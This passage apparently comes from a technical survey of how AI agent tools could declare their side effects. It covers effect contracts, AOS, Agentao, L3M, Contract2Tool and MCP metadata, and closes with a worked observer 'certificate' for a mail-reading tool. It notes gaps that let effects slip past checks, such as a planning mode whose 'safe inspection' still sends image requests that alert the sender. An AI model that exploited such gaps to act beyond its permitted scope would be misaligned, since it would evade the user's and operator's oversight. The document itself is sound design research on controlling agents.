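*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* proposes effect contracts, which would list the resources an operation may access, the data it may send, who receives that data, and the changes it may make to outside systems. Of the proposals here, this comes closest to naming observers, because the contract includes recipients. For example, the contract for `get_message` would list an email's sender as the recipient of an image request. A program could then compare the contract with the user's policy before each call. The contract must be accurate, because listing too many effects blocks useful work and any omitted effect goes unchecked. Effect contracts are still a design direction and have not been tested as a system.

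*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) suggests that a tool's definition include a class of side effect, quotas, conditions that hold after the call, and audit requirements. These entries would add the auditor and the people who share the quota as observers, whom most other schemes leave out. *Agentao* (2026), a program for running agents, defines modes by what they forbid. Its planning mode, meant for thinking without side effects, denies writes to files, memory and the task list, but allows "safe inspection". Requesting an image is not one of these writes, so a mail reader that counts as safe inspection could load an image and alert the sender while the agent is only planning.

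Timing matters too. A runtime can use the effect classes of Mohammadi and colleagues to identify which effects can wait, and delaying those helps prevent phantom compensation. Precise timing gets less attention. For instance, Kovalenko and Redchych give each tool a simulated delay, but their declarations have no entry for one call making a later one faster, so they would not reveal a cache.

Some proposals can also handle combinations of tools. Kovalenko and Redchych's tools declare which resources they read and write, so a program can work out whether two calls interact. If `get_message` declared a write to the flag and `recently_opened()` declared a read of it, the conflict would be easy to find. ETAS adds ordering rules that apply across agents, such as one requiring a request for approval before any change. One open MCP proposal, written jointly by GitHub and OpenAI, concerns how trustworthy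 and how sensitive data are, and could help a client notice when a session combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out.

All of these declarations can be wrong, and the proposals differ most in what happens when they are. In *L3M* (2026), a tool's code can reach files or the network only through declared classes of effects, and it needs a token that limits its access. The system uses these declarations to determine how much review a call needs, and it refuses to start if a tool is declared more reversible than its effects allow. This gives much better evidence than a label, but it works only for tools written for that system, which excludes a mail service on someone else's server. *Contract2Tool* (2026) tries to learn a tool's preconditions and effects from evidence about the tool, without assuming they have been declared. A learned contract can't include an effect that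 left no trace in the evidence, so which observers count again depends on what was recorded.

The surrounding program still needs to check a tool call's effects even when the language model is told about them. Kovalenko and Redchych trained small models to ask for confirmation before irreversible calls. Models that never saw the effect labels learned to associate asking with particular tool names, and lost much of the habit when given new tools. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little.

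### A certificate for `get_message`

A certificate can combine these elements. It starts with the conditions under which it applies, here for an invented version and an invented second tool:

```
Operation:    get_message(id), version 2.1
Other tools:  search_messages, which returns identifiers only
Returns:      message body (untrusted, possibly private)
Valid until:  the version or the tool list changes,
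              and for 30 days at most
```

The table below has an entry for each observer. Its last column records the evidence, because Trofimov and Novikov recommend distinguishing established properties from those that are only assumed or unknown.

| Observer and interface | Effects it may notice | Laws that hold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling agent: returned values, no clock | a failed call once the quota runs out | delete, repeat, and swap with another read, if the quota can't run out | established by analysis of the code |
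| User: mailbox in a mail program | "read" flag turns on | repeat, and swap with another read | assumed after paired tests |
| Other agents on the account: returned values, millisecond clock | faster reads of the same message, fewer requests left | none | assumed after paired tests |
| Operator: its own servers and their traffic | cache entry, flag, one log line, one request from the quota, a request for each remote image at the address in the message | none, but no effects beyond this list | assumed from the supplier's statement |
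| Sender: requests at her server, kept indefinitely | a request for each image, with its time | none | effect established with a test image |
| Auditor: access log, kept for a year | one line per call | deletion must be noticeable | assumed from the supplier's statement |
| Anyone else, including an adversary who can time the agent's replies | unknown | none | unknown |

The supplier could publish this today in `_meta`, a field in MCP's tool definitions that accepts entries under a supplier's own name. MCP's maintainers recommend using the field to try out an idea before proposing a new annotation. Existing clients wouldn't be able to interpret the entry, so at first it would mainly help organizations that run both the server and the client.

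A client that reads the certificate can tell that it shouldn't fetch messages speculatively, because their senders would find out. It can run two calls in parallel if at least two requests remain and nobody minds who gets the faster read. A retry would use another request and might signal the sender again, but many users would accept that to get the message. The client can skip approval only if the user has agreed to let senders know.

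The supplier can also use the certificate to see what to improve. If the tool fetched messages with `BODY.PEEK[]`, which doesn't set the `\Seen` flag, and stopped loading images, neither the user nor the sender could detect the fetch. It would still add a log line, change the cache and use some of the quota. A client could then fetch a few messages in advance without revealing this to anyone outside, as long as it left enough of the quota for the other agents on the account.
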